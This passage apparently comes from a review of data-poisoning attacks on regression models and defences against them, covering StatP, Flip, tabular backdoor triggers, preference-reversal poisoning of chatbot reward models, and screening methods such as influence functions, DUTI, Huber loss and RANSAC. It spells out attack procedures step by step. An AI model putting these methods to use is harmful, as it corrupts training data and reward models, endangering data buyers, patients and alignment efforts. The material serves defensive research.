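The first row is the attack adapted from classification. On house prices, rounding the starting label to the limit more than tripled the attack's damage. Letting the label change afterwards added nothing, which is expected if the label was already at its worst value. The largest increase in damage came from measuring the error on separate unpoisoned samples. The house-price model had 275 features and fewer than 500 training samples, so its error on the training data was probably a poor guide to its error on new houses.

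This kind of attack is hard to apply to categorical features and large models. The search changes features smoothly, but a category such as roof type cannot take a value halfway between two options. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) treats each category as a yes-or-no decision inside the optimisation and reports stronger attacks than earlier methods on two public datasets. For large models, Müller and colleagues point out that the time needed to solve for the weights' response grows with the cube of the number of weights. A network with a million weights would need around 10¹⁸ operations for each solution. The method also assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, which neural networks seldom do.

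### StatP, a shortcut to the corners

If the worst samples lie near the corners, an attacker can skip the search and place them there directly. StatP, Jagielski and colleagues' second attack, does this in four steps:

1. Estimate the averages of the features and how they vary together.
2. Draw random samples from a normal distribution with those values.
3. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
4. Ask the model for its prediction at each sample, and set the label to the opposite end of the range.

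An attacker using StatP does not need the training data or to know which algorithm the model uses. On house prices, StatP took about a tenth of a second to produce its samples, while the optimisation attack took between five and seven minutes. StatP usually did less damage, but of the six combinations of model and dataset, it matched the optimisation attack in two and beat it by 11 per cent in another.

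The attack needs access to a trained model, which Müller and colleagues doubt a realistic attacker would have. A contributor to a new dataset has no model to query, because the buyer has not trained one yet. The objection is weaker when the buyer regularly retrains a model already in public use, or when the attacker has enough similar data to train a substitute.

Jagielski and colleagues describe StatP's samples as similar in distribution to the training data, since the random draw uses the same averages and covariances, while Müller and colleagues describe a few isolated clusters in which every value is extreme. The second description fits the finished samples better, because StatP rounds each value to its minimum or maximum after the draw. The samples look less odd when the features are yes-or-no, since those are always 0 or 1 anyway, than when they are quantities such as age or floor area,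 which are rarely at their minimum or maximum.

### Flip, and why flexible models resist StatP

Müller and colleagues designed Flip for an attacker who knows nothing about the model and cannot query it. He has only some data of the same kind as the training data and the range of plausible labels. For each sample, he calculates the distance from its label to the farther end of the range. He picks the samples with the largest distances and moves their labels to that end, leaving the features unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label of 0.05 becomes 1 and a label of 0.95 becomes 0. He uses samples with labels near 0.5 only if he doesn't have enough others.

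The poisoned samples that Flip produces therefore depend on how the data are distributed. Simonov (2024) found in *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression* that 85 per cent of the Warfarin doses lie in the lowest 15 per cent of the range. On such data, Flip would mostly copy patients on very low doses and record them as needing the highest dose.

Both attacks work on a linear model because it cannot fit false labels in the corners of the feature space without changing its predictions elsewhere. Honest samples rarely have extreme values for every feature, so a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, can fit StatP's false labels in the corners and still predict honest cases correctly. With 10 per cent StatP samples, a neural network's error in Müller and colleagues' tests rose only from 0.051 to 0.055, or about 8 per cent. The main text calls this error MSE, but the supplement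 discusses the same experiment in terms of the mean absolute error, the average size of a residual. That fits these figures better, because most learners in the study had a clean MSE near 0.003.

Flip puts false labels in the same region of feature space as the honest samples. If nine honest patients have the same features and a label of 0.1, and a flipped copy has the label 1, the prediction with the lowest squared error for all ten is their average, 0.19. A more flexible model can't do better, because it can give only one prediction for each set of features. Real patients seldom match exactly, so a very flexible model could still memorise a flipped sample without changing its predictions for other patients, but a model that smooths over neighbouring patients will shift its predictions for all of them.

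| Attack | What the attacker changes | What he needs | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation attack | features and labels, step by step | the learning algorithm and the training data or similar data | linear models |
| StatP | features and labels, straight to the limits | averages and covariances, and answers from a model | linear models |
| Flip | labels only | similar data and the range of plausible labels | linear and nonlinear models |

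### Damage from the optimisation attack

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on datasets of house prices, loan interest rates and Warfarin doses. They took 1,400 records from each dataset and used a third, about 470 unpoisoned samples, for training. They added poisoned samples at rates from 4 to 20 per cent and averaged the results over five runs.

In the worst case among all the combinations tested, the MSE was 155.7 times that of the clean model. For ridge regression on house prices, the optimisation attack raised the MSE by a factor of 60, but the attacks did much less damage on the loan data. The loan data do not fit a straight line well, so the clean model was already inaccurate and a poisoned sample could not lie as far from the honest ones.

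The highest MSE in their tables is 0.369, for LASSO on house prices. This is worse than always predicting 0.5, which would give an MSE of at most 0.25 because all labels lie between 0 and 1. A buyer who tested the poisoned model on a few genuine sales would see at once that something was wrong. The factor of 155.7 is also large in good part because the clean model was so accurate. If that factor comes from this same case, as seems likely, the clean MSE was only about 0.002.

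For Warfarin, they compared the model's predicted doses before and after a 20 per cent attack. The paper's introduction gives 93.49 per cent as the average change for 75 per cent of patients. In the results table, however, that figure is the lower quartile for LASSO, so those patients' doses changed by at least 93.49 per cent and the average change among them was higher. The table below restates the results on this basis.

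| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) | Dose changed by at least (ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.2% | 31.5% |
| 75% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 139.3% | 151.0% |
| 25% | 224.1% | 274.2% |
| 10% | 358.9% | 459.6% |

The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a 139 per cent increase would raise it to about 72 mg. A dose cannot fall by more than 100 per cent unless the model predicts a negative dose, so most of the largest changes must be overdoses. At a poisoning rate of 8 per cent, half the patients still had their dose changed by about 75 per cent or more.

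### Damage from Flip

Müller and colleagues ran Flip on 26 datasets, with up to 10,000 samples from each. They gave the attacker a random quarter of each dataset, trained on 60 per cent and tested on the remaining 15 per cent. They tried poisoning rates of up to 10 per cent on seven learners, four linear and three nonlinear. At a rate of 4 per cent, the MSE of most learners doubled, and above that it kept rising in proportion to the rate.

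The table breaks down their Warfarin result by learner at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent. It gives the mean absolute error of the predicted dose. A dose is acceptable if it is within 20 per cent of the dose the patient needed.

| Learner | Clean error | Error with 2% poison | Fall in patients given an acceptable dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22% |
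| Elastic net (both penalties) | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | none (1% rise) |
| Kernel ridge (nonlinear) | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21% |
| Support vector regression (nonlinear) | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14% |
| Neural network (nonlinear) | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11% |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 21% |

Huber regression was almost unaffected. It penalizes large residuals in proportion to their size instead of squaring them, and Flip's labels produce very large residuals. An attacker who expected this could choose less extreme labels, so the result is as much evidence that Flip is a crude attack as that Huber regression is safe. Poisoning reduced the number of acceptable doses less for the neural network than for the linear models, but the network was less accurate to begin with, and its error after poisoning was higher than theirs.

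The attacker in these tests had a random quarter of the real dataset, more than a stranger on a marketplace could normally obtain. But Flip needs this data only as a source of plausible features, and someone who does the tasks honestly for a while will see many of those.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Much of the gap between an increase by a factor of 155.7 and an increase of 29 per cent comes from how the error was measured. The factor of 155.7 is in mean squared error (MSE), so the typical error (the square root of the MSE) grew about 12.5 times. By the same conversion, a doubled MSE means a typical error 41 per cent larger. The 29 per cent is a rise in mean absolute error, which involves no squaring. It is also a median over seven learners, while 155.7 is the highest value in its study.

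The poisoning rates on the Warfarin data also differ, at 20 per cent and 2 per cent. On a large marketplace, one determined person could reach only the lower rate, so the 2 per cent figure is more useful to most data buyers.

The same share of poisoned samples can also do more damage when the training set has few samples per feature, because the honest data then constrain the model's weights less. Jagielski and colleagues' Warfarin model had 167 features and about 470 honest training samples, fewer than three per feature. Müller and colleagues had 177 features and about 3,300 training samples, nearly 19 per feature. A buyer with a small dataset and many features should therefore expect more damage than Müller and colleagues found.

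Knowing the training data seems to help an attacker less than one might expect. Jagielski and colleagues also built poisoned samples from a substitute dataset and added them to the real one. On the Warfarin data, this optimisation attack did 9 per cent more damage to LASSO and 30 per cent more to ridge than the same attack built with the real training data. On house prices, it did 78 per cent more damage to LASSO but less than half as much to ridge. An attacker with less information should not do better, so these gains suggest that the search often fails to find the most damaging samples, or that results from five runs are quite noisy. The attacker in these tests still knew the features and the learning algorithm, neither of which is needed for the Flip attack.

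Müller and colleagues compared Flip only with StatP, and Flip consistently beat it when they averaged over all seven learners. Their results therefore do not show how Flip would compare with the optimisation attack on a linear model at the same rate.

Papers can report very different figures even for the same attack. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* reports an MSE of 0.085 for the optimisation attack on LASSO with house price data and 20 per cent poisoning, while Jagielski and colleagues reported 0.369. Different starting labels or error measures could account for most of the gap, as the earlier table of variants shows.

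That paper's own attack, Nopt, gives higher figures than the older optimisation attack on all four of its datasets, including 0.15 against 0.036 for ridge regression on bicycle hire. These figures do not show that Nopt makes predictions for honest cases worse than the optimisation attack does. Nopt maximises the loss on the whole training set, including the poisoned samples, and the paper likewise describes the damage as the effect on the model's MSE on the training data. A false sample far from the line raises that loss even if the line hardly moves.

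### Attacks on chosen predictions

A targeted attack is meant to go unnoticed by a buyer who tests the model on ordinary cases. Jagielski and colleagues note that their method covers targeted attacks if the attacker measures the error only on the cases he cares about, but they did not test this. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) describes another method, in which the attacker chooses the weights he wants the model to have and then adds samples that bring the trained model close to them. The method was designed for classification, but the paper extends it to regression by treating the label as one more feature.

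A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model give a false prediction whenever the input contains a certain trigger. In image recognition, the trigger might be a sticker on a road sign. Tabular data can't contain a physical object like this, so Simonov, in a master's thesis, used a combination of ordinary feature values instead, such as an age between 40 and 50 together with a height between 160 and 180. The attacker finds the training samples that fall in this region and raises their labels.

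Simonov tested this on linear regression with 1,121 house sales and 4,683 Warfarin patients, at poisoning rates from about 1.2 to 6.4 per cent. At rates above 2 per cent, the predicted prices and doses inside the region rose to between 2.9 and 5.7 times their original level. On the Warfarin data, the mean squared error reached 0.3 inside the region with the best trigger and never exceeded 0.02 outside it. On house prices, the error inside was only about three times the error outside, so the attack was weaker and easier to notice.

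This works even on a linear model because the data have many features. In the ten-sample example, the model had only one slope, so the false label at x = 1 also raised the prediction at x = 0. The Warfarin data have 205 features after preparation, and Simonov's best triggers used 50 to 60 of them. With that many weights, the model can raise its predictions for one unusual combination of values and change its other predictions only slightly. Simonov's attacker changes the labels of samples already in the dataset. A marketplace contributor could do this only to samples he supplied or labelled himself, but he could also add new samples with the same combination of values.

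Backdoors also work on neural networks that predict numbers from images. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that defences designed for classifiers fail on these networks because their output can take infinitely many values. A defender can test each of a classifier's classes for a trigger that leads to it, but cannot test every possible number.

### Poisoned comparisons in reward models

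The reward models that score a chatbot's answers often learn from comparisons instead of numbers. A paid rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developers train the model to give that answer the higher score. The rater never supplies a score, so a dishonest one has no label to push to the end of a range. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes arguably the most realistic attacker as an annotator who can only reverse preferences on the pairs he receives, and analyses the minimum cost of the reversals needed to steer the reward model to a chosen target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simple class of models, it finds that each reversal shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model's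 current weights, which makes the effect easier to work out in advance. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how reversing the preferences on one topic makes a reward model misjudge answers on that topic, although the attacker there runs the training platform and is not a rater. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker adds whole new pairs, which the experiments found difficult to detect. Some reward models are trained on ratings instead, and a dishonest rater can shift their labels as in any other regression model. In the one Wang and colleagues built from scores of 0 to 4, he can move a label by as much as four points.

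## Why checking samples by hand does not scale

A data buyer who distrusts the contributors could have someone check every sample before training. Weerasinghe and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because crowd-sourced datasets are so large and complex. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) calls full manual review impossible in many applications, even where an expert could recognise every wrong label. For many datasets, the lack of anything to check a label against is a bigger obstacle than size.

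### The cost of looking at everything

At one minute per sample, checking 100,000 samples takes 1,667 hours, or about 42 weeks of full-time work. For work of this kind, *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) paid master's students 16 euros an hour to compare AI-generated answers with reference answers. The table shows what checking the datasets described earlier would cost at that wage and one minute per sample.

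| What the reviewer checks | Items | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin patients | 4,683 | 78 | €1,250 |
| KonIQ-10k, one average score per photograph | 10,073 | 168 | €2,700 |
| HelpSteer2, rated answers | about 21,000 | 350 | €5,600 |
| A dataset of 100,000 samples | 100,000 | 1,667 | €26,700 |
| KonIQ-10k, every single rating | 1.2 million | 20,000 | €320,000 |

The cost of reviewing a dataset grows in proportion to its size, but so does the cost of buying the samples. A one-minute check costs about 27 cents, roughly a quarter of the price of a $1 survey response, so a buyer who can afford 100,000 such responses can probably afford to have them checked. This counts against the conclusion in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) that nobody can review a large dataset in full because review costs grow with its size.

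Checking samples by hand is prohibitively expensive when the samples are cheap. A contributor rates a photograph in seconds, so a one-minute check would cost more than the rating did. A buyer who trains only on each photograph's average score can check the averages in 168 hours instead of the 20,000 hours needed to check all the ratings, but cannot tell from an odd average which of the roughly 120 ratings behind it are false.

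### Nothing to compare a label with

Suppose a reviewer sees a house of 120 square metres with a price of 410,000, and similar houses sell for between 350,000 and 450,000. The sample does not show whether the house actually sold for 400,000 instead. She would have to look up the sale in a register, if one exists. She cannot repeat a blood-pressure reading that a patient took at home last month, because the patient's blood pressure has changed since.

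Someone checking a photograph labelled "cat" can compare the label with the image. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how much this helps. They built 16 datasets of 1,000 small photographs each, poisoned 10 per cent of the samples, and gave each dataset to three professionals from data-labelling companies, 48 people in all. When the attacker had changed only the labels, the professionals caught 91.67 per cent of the poisoned samples. When the attacker had changed only the images, leaving the labels correct, they missed more than 86 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for random guessing.

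In regression, a false label within the normal range resembles the second case, since the reviewer sees nothing out of place. This is an inference from evidence about small photographs, but the reason reviewers fail is the same for numbers. Reviewers can still catch the extreme labels that StatP and Flip produce, since someone who knows the local market would question a price of four million for the house in the example.

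People make many mistakes even with the evidence in front of them. Brunello and colleagues audited two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. The creators of one, MALLS, said humans had checked its test set, but 42 of the first 100 translations were wrong. The two auditors, both trained in logic, initially disagreed about whether a translation was correct in 7 per cent of the MALLS cases and 9.1 per cent of those from the other dataset.

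If a reviewer knew the right label for every sample, the buyer could train on her labels and would not need the contributors' labels. Buyers pay for data because they lack this knowledge, so a reviewer can usually judge only whether a label is plausible.

### When few samples are poisoned

Suppose that 2 per cent of 100,000 samples are poisoned, and that a reviewer catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. She catches 1,800 poisoned samples, misses 200 and flags 4,900 honest ones, so only 27 per cent of the samples she flags are poisoned. Because honest samples outnumber poisoned ones by 49 to 1, even a 5 per cent error rate on them produces more false alarms than there are poisoned samples.

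The professionals in Zeng and colleagues' study wrongly flagged 9.13 per cent of the clean samples. *SCR* (2026) describes an automatic screen for image datasets that caught at least 98 per cent of poisoned samples in every setting tested, with average false-flag rates below 2 per cent. The table applies these rates to the same 100,000 samples.

| Reviewer | Poisoned samples caught | Poisoned samples missed | Honest samples flagged | Flags that are right | Poison left if the buyer drops every flagged sample |
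|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed reviewer (90%, 5%) | 1,800 | 200 | 4,900 | 27% | 0.21% |
| Professionals, false labels | 1,833 | 167 | 8,947 | 17% | 0.19% |
| Professionals, altered features only | 280 | 1,720 | 8,947 | 3% | 1.9% |
| SCR | 1,960 | 40 | 1,960 | 50% | 0.04% |

The last column shows that false alarms do less harm than one might expect from the 27 per cent. A buyer who drops every sample the assumed reviewer flagged loses 5 per cent of the honest data and cuts the poisoning rate to about a tenth of what it was. False alarms matter more if the buyer refuses to pay the contributors whose samples were flagged. They also matter more if they fall mostly on unusual samples, such as very large houses, because the model then learns little about such cases.

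Missed samples are the greater problem. In the third row, the buyer throws away almost 9,000 honest samples and leaves the poisoning rate nearly unchanged. People may also miss more in long, routine work than in a test of 1,000 pictures. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) compared the labels people gave in batches of more than 10,000 items with an expert's later corrections. The labels they assigned were nearly always right, but for most labels they missed many cases, often about half. The comparison covered only items on which people and an AI model had disagreed, so it probably exaggerates how much they missed overall.

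A second reviewer can reduce the false alarms. If she has the same error rates and checks only the 6,700 flagged samples, she keeps the flags on 1,620 poisoned and 245 honest samples, so 87 per cent of the remaining flags are right. This takes another 112 hours and raises the number of missed poisoned samples from 200 to 380. These figures hold only if the two reviewers make independent mistakes, which is doubtful, since an honest record of an odd house is likely to look odd to both.

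### Harm spread over many samples

An attacker can also use poisoned samples that each look like ordinary noise. Take the 900 honest samples from the earlier example, spread evenly over nine positions on the line y = x, with random label errors of standard deviation 0.1. The attacker adds 100 samples at x = 1 with the label 0.85 instead of 1. About one in fifteen honest samples at x = 1 falls at least that far below the line by chance, so no single poisoned label is suspicious.

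Together, the hundred poisoned samples lower the slope from 1 to 0.94, a change more than five times the error that noise alone would typically cause in a dataset of this size. Removing any one of them raises the slope by only about 0.0004, and removing an honest sample with the same label would raise it by the same amount. A hundred identical labels might reveal the attack, but the attacker can scatter them around 0.85, because the slope depends only on their average.

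Comparing groups of samples can reveal what a sample-by-sample check misses. In the example, the average label at x = 1 is 0.925, while the averages at the other eight positions lie close to the line y = x. But with hundreds of features, the buyer has to know which groups to compare. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, planted errors in three tables and gave two data scientists an hour per table to improve a model by cleaning its training data. The model improved by 6.2 per cent on a table of 408 rows, by 2.5 per cent on one of 9,160 rows, and not at all on 100,000 hotel bookings. One error in the bookings shifted every lead time for 2016 by 10, which no one could detect from a single row.

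### Finding an attack and removing it

If a reviewer could recognise poisoned samples on sight, a small random selection would be enough to reveal an attack. The chance that m randomly chosen samples include at least one poisoned sample is

1 − (1 − ε)^m

If 2 per cent of the samples are poisoned, a buyer who checks 149 at random has a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one poisoned sample. The number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset. The check would take two and a half hours and cost about 40 euros. If 0.1 per cent are poisoned, the buyer would need to check 2,995 samples for the same chance, which would take about 50 hours.

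Reviewers have to check many more samples if they sometimes flag honest ones by mistake. The assumed reviewer would flag about seven of 149 samples from a clean dataset and about ten from one with 2 per cent poison, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She would have to check about 2,000 samples to tell the two datasets apart with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, and the buyer would have to know exactly how often she flags honest samples. The ordinary junk in marketplace data makes the task even harder.

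Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that a buyer who discovers poisoning may discard the whole training set. This can defeat the attack, but the buyer then has to pay for new data, perhaps from the same marketplace and the same attacker. If the attacker only wanted to delay a competitor, the attack has still succeeded.

A buyer who wants to keep the honest samples has to find the poisoned ones individually. If samples are picked at random, even a reviewer who makes no mistakes has to check half the dataset to remove half the poisoned samples, and all of it to remove them all. Removal takes less work only if the reviewer has some way to know which samples to check.

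### Reviewing the most influential samples first

Influence functions estimate how much a trained model depends on each of its training samples. The obvious way to measure this is to remove a sample, retrain the model and compare, but with 100,000 samples that means training 100,000 models. Koh and Liang showed how to approximate the result from a single trained model:

change in the weights when sample z is removed ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

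Here N is the number of training samples, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights, and H is the same matrix of second derivatives that an attacker uses to decide where to move a poisoned sample. The buyer can use this formula to find samples that have changed the model a lot.

If the buyer knows of a wrong prediction, influence functions can trace it to the samples responsible. Koh and Liang altered a dataset of diabetic patients so that only four of some 20,000 were children, three of whom had returned to hospital. A model trained on this data to predict which patients would return misjudged many other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients.

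A buyer with no known errors can use self-influence, which estimates how much the model's error on a sample would grow if that sample were left out of training. For linear regression, this ranks samples by squared residual times leverage. In the ten-sample example, the poisoned sample at (1, 0) scores 0.144 and the next highest, the honest sample at x = 1, scores 0.021, so a reviewer who starts at the top of the list finds the poisoned sample first.

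Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 e-mails labelled as spam or not spam. They reversed a random 10 per cent of the labels and simulated a reviewer who corrected every false label she reached. Checking e-mails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset faster than starting with the worst-fitting ones or choosing at random. However, the simulated reviewer always knew the right answer, and the false labels were random. An attacker can instead choose samples that rank low on the list.

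In the attack with 100 labels of 0.85, about 170 of the 900 honest samples would typically have a higher self-influence than the poisoned ones. The reviewer would have to check those first, and would then find nothing odd about the poisoned samples.

Zeng and colleagues found that ranking samples by self-influence can work worse than choosing at random. They used it to pick the 100 images most likely to be clean from a class in which an attacker had planted false labels. On average, 72 were clean, while a random choice would have given about 83, possibly because similar poisoned samples reinforce each other, so removing only one barely changes the model. Training the network and computing the scores took about seven hours on one graphics processor for a standard dataset of small images.

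Koh and Liang left open the question of how whole groups of samples influence a model. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, explain that removing a group can change the model too much for the approximation to hold. Their correction brought the estimates for linear models closer to the true effect. But the reviewer still has to decide which groups to test, and even 100 samples can form more than 10²⁹ groups.

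### Starting from a few trusted samples

DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items) uses a trusted set to find wrong labels. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, assume that the buyer can have experts verify a few samples, though far too few to train a model on. DUTI searches for the smallest set of label changes that would make a model trained on the changed data predict the trusted samples correctly. A reviewer then checks the samples whose labels DUTI would change.

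For regression with squared loss, DUTI chooses a change δᵢ for each training label to minimise

(1/m) Σ cⱼ (ỹⱼ − f(x̃ⱼ))² + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ + δᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (γ/N) Σ |δᵢ|

where f is the model trained on the changed labels yᵢ + δᵢ, and (x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ) are the m trusted samples, each with a confidence weight cⱼ. The first term penalises errors on the trusted samples. The second requires the changed labels to fit the model trained on them, and the third keeps most of the changes at zero.

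The ten-sample example shows why the second term is necessary. Suppose the buyer verifies one new sample, (1, 1), for which the poisoned model predicts 0.73. Raising the poisoned label at x = 1 from 0 to 1 restores the line y = x, but so does raising the honest label there from 1 to 2, because the fit depends only on the sum of the two labels. Both changes are the same size and make the trusted sample fit. After the second change, the two labels at x = 1 are 0 and 2, and the line misses each of them by 1. The second term therefore favours changing the poisoned label.

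The buyer also sets a budget, the number of samples the reviewer is willing to check. DUTI starts with a large γ, which allows hardly any changes, and halves it until it has flagged more samples than the budget allows. It then lists the samples in the order it flagged them, with a suggested correct label for each.

Zhang, Zhu and Wright tested DUTI on 100 points along a wave with two peaks. They turned the second peak upside down, which gave 24 points false labels that agreed with one another, and placed three trusted samples near one side of it. DUTI's first 25 flags included false labels across the whole peak. Influence functions, which also used the trusted samples, flagged only points close to those samples and missed half of the false labels.

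With DUTI, the buyer still has to establish true labels, but only for a handful of samples instead of 100,000. Those samples must lie where the model is wrong. In the ten-sample example, the poisoned line crosses the true one at x ≈ 0.29, so a trusted sample there would agree with the poisoned model and would not help detect the poisoning. A trusted sample can also disagree with the model when every label is honest, for instance because a straight line was fitted to a curved relationship, and DUTI then flags honest samples. The 2018 version was also limited to a few thousand training samples because it has to work out the retrained model at every step of its search.

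The trusted set must also be free of poison. Zeng and colleagues tested five other defences that rely on a trusted set, all for classifiers. One detector caught 99.95 per cent of poisoned images when given 100 clean images, but only 3.11 per cent when one of the 100 was poisoned. Although they did not test DUTI, a buyer who picks "trusted" samples from the crowd's data by eye takes the same kind of risk.

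### AI reviewers

Running an AI model on 100,000 samples costs far less than 26,700 euros, so reviewers increasingly use one to decide which samples to check. *ACT as Human* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is wrong and uses it to choose which samples people review within a fixed budget. BayesClean, a defence by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, also flags suspicious samples, based on the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

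Using a model to choose which samples people check works well when the sample itself contains evidence of the error. Brunello and colleagues had an AI model judge each logical translation, and people reviewed the ones it rejected. They reached 90 per cent correct labels after reviewing fewer than 20 per cent of the samples, compared with more than 76 per cent for unguided review. The model wrongly rejected only about 3 per cent of the correct translations in one dataset. But more than 40 per cent of the labels were wrong to begin with. If only 2 per cent of samples were poisoned, the same false alarm rate would flag more clean samples than there were poisoned ones.

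Other comparisons found higher error rates. In *Knowing Before Saying*, people and GPT-4o mini agreed on between 90.9 and 94.8 per cent of 1,000 test samples, although the people had a reference answer for each. A buyer who sent every disagreement to a second reviewer would have to recheck 5 to 9 per cent of the dataset to find a 2 per cent attack. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) asked AI models to mark errors in texts, and none agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. GPT-4o found many of the errors largely because it marked too much.

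When an AI reviewer and a contributor agree on a sample, it usually gets no further check. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) examined all 46 disagreements between AI models and the original annotators of one dataset and traced many to mistakes by the annotators, but could not show how often both had made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are a concern for crowd-sourced data because many contributors use AI themselves, and a reviewer built on the same model may well approve that model's errors.

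Detection was worst in the test closest to a crowd-sourcing attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 honest ones (just under 2 per cent) and tried several automatic filters and an AI judge. Most versions found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. The poisoned examples were well-written mathematics exercises with nothing visibly wrong, much like a false house price within the normal range.

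Bendinelli and colleagues also gave their three tables to four AI models. The models detected errors within a row, such as implausibly high fish consumption in landlocked countries, but none detected the shift in the hotel bookings, even though they could score each cleaned version on data known to be correct, which most buyers cannot do. With ten times the computing budget, one model's improvement on the bookings rose from 0.08 to 1.9 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may well search a table more thoroughly, but they still cannot verify what a particular house sold for without access to the record of the sale.

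### When a buyer can check everything

A buyer can have a small, valuable dataset checked in full, as happened with HelpSteer2. The Warfarin data came from research centres that presumably kept their patients' files. Even at ten minutes a patient, comparing all 4,683 records with those files would take about 780 hours and cost about 12,500 euros, which is not much for a model that sets drug doses. However, the centres would have to let outsiders see the files, because otherwise a dishonest centre would be checking its own records.

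Even a large dataset can be quick to check if an independent record exists. For example, a program can compare a million house prices with a public register of sales in minutes. Without such a record, a full check can be impossible for a dataset of any size. A buyer with only 100 blood-pressure readings from patients' homes could read them all in under two hours and still not know which were true. Weerasinghe and colleagues' doubt is therefore justified for large sets of cheap labels and for labels that only the contributor could observe, but not for data that someone can compare with a reliable source at a reasonable cost.

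## Dropping the samples that fit worst

A data buyer with no independent record to check labels against can still measure how well each sample fits the rest. A program can compute every residual from a fitted model in a fraction of a second, and in the ten-sample example the poisoned sample has by far the largest. Statisticians have used residuals this way since at least the 1960s to protect regression against noise and faulty measurements, and researchers on poisoning have adapted their methods to deliberate attacks. Detecting poisoned samples this way is difficult because the model used to compute the residuals was fitted to those samples too.

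### Huber's loss

Least squares squares every residual. The statistician Peter Huber proposed a loss that squares only the small ones:

ρ(e) = ½e²  if |e| ≤ δ

ρ(e) = δ|e| − ½δ²  if |e| > δ

Here e is the residual and δ is a threshold that the buyer sets. Beyond the threshold, the loss grows linearly, so doubling a very large residual roughly doubles the loss instead of quadrupling it.

In a linear model, a sample's effect on each weight is its residual multiplied by the matching feature. Huber loss caps the size of the residual in this product at δ but does not limit the feature. An attacker therefore gains little by making a label more extreme, but can still gain by moving the features further from the average.

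With the nine honest samples on the line y = x, the effect of poisoned samples depends on where the attacker places them. If δ is very small, Huber's loss is nearly proportional to the sum of the absolute residuals. An attacker can then add eight samples with the label 0 at x = 0.5, the middle of the data, without moving the fitted line. At x = 1, the line withstands only three such samples, and five would change its slope to −0.33. At x = 4, a single sample would change the slope to −0.14. A range check would reject x = 4, but in a dataset with hundreds of features an attacker can get high leverage from an unusual combination of values that are each within range.

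This helps to explain why tests of Huber regression disagree sharply. On the Warfarin data, its dosing error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46 under Flip, the label-only attack by Müller and colleagues. Flip copies the features of real patients, so its samples have ordinary leverage and very large residuals, which is the case Huber's loss handles best.

Weerasinghe and colleagues tested Huber regression against the optimisation attack, which also alters the features. On house-price data with 274 features, the MSE of Huber regression was up to 99.81 per cent higher than that of undefended ridge regression. Jagielski and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness on poisoned house-price data, where the MSE of Huber regression was 3.28 times that of undefended ridge regression.

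The number of features also matters. In least squares, the samples' leverages add up to the number of values the model fits. Weerasinghe and colleagues' house-price model had 275 such values (274 weights and a constant) and 840 training samples, so the average leverage without a penalty would be 0.33. An average sample would pull the model towards itself enough to reduce its own error by a third. In Müller and colleagues' Warfarin data, the average leverage would be about 0.05. The two tests also used different attacks and poisoning rates, so they do not show how much of the gap is due to leverage alone.

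### RANSAC

RANSAC, short for "random sample consensus", tries to fit a model before any poisoned sample can influence it. Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published it in 1981 for image analysis. It works as follows:

1. Draw a small group of samples at random and fit a model to it.
2. Count how many samples in the whole dataset lie within a set distance of that model.
3. Repeat a fixed number of times with new groups.
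4. Keep the model that the most samples agree with, and refit it to those samples.

In the ten-sample example, any two honest samples give the line y = x, which passes through nine of the ten samples. Two samples picked at random have an 80 per cent chance of both being honest, so a few tries are enough to find this line.

When a model has many features, a random group of samples large enough to fit it almost always includes poisoned ones. A model with 275 values to fit needs at least 275 samples. If 20 per cent of the samples are poisoned, the chance that a random group of that size contains none of them is 0.8²⁷⁵, or about 2 in 10²⁷. A penalty on the weights allows the model to be fitted to a smaller group, but the resulting model is crude and fits many honest samples poorly too.

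Weerasinghe and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The table shows how each method changed the MSE compared with an undefended ridge model. Each pair gives the figure for an attack that started from labels pushed to 0 or 1, then for one that started from 1 − y.

| Dataset | Features | Huber | RANSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | +100% / +47% | +53% / +62% |
| Radio transmissions (simulated) | 111 | +29% / +7% | +20% / +62% |
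| Loans | 88 | +22% / +24% | +33% / +23% |
| Electricity grid (simulated) | 12 | −7% / −2% | −6% / −1% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −36% / −40% | −70% / −83% |

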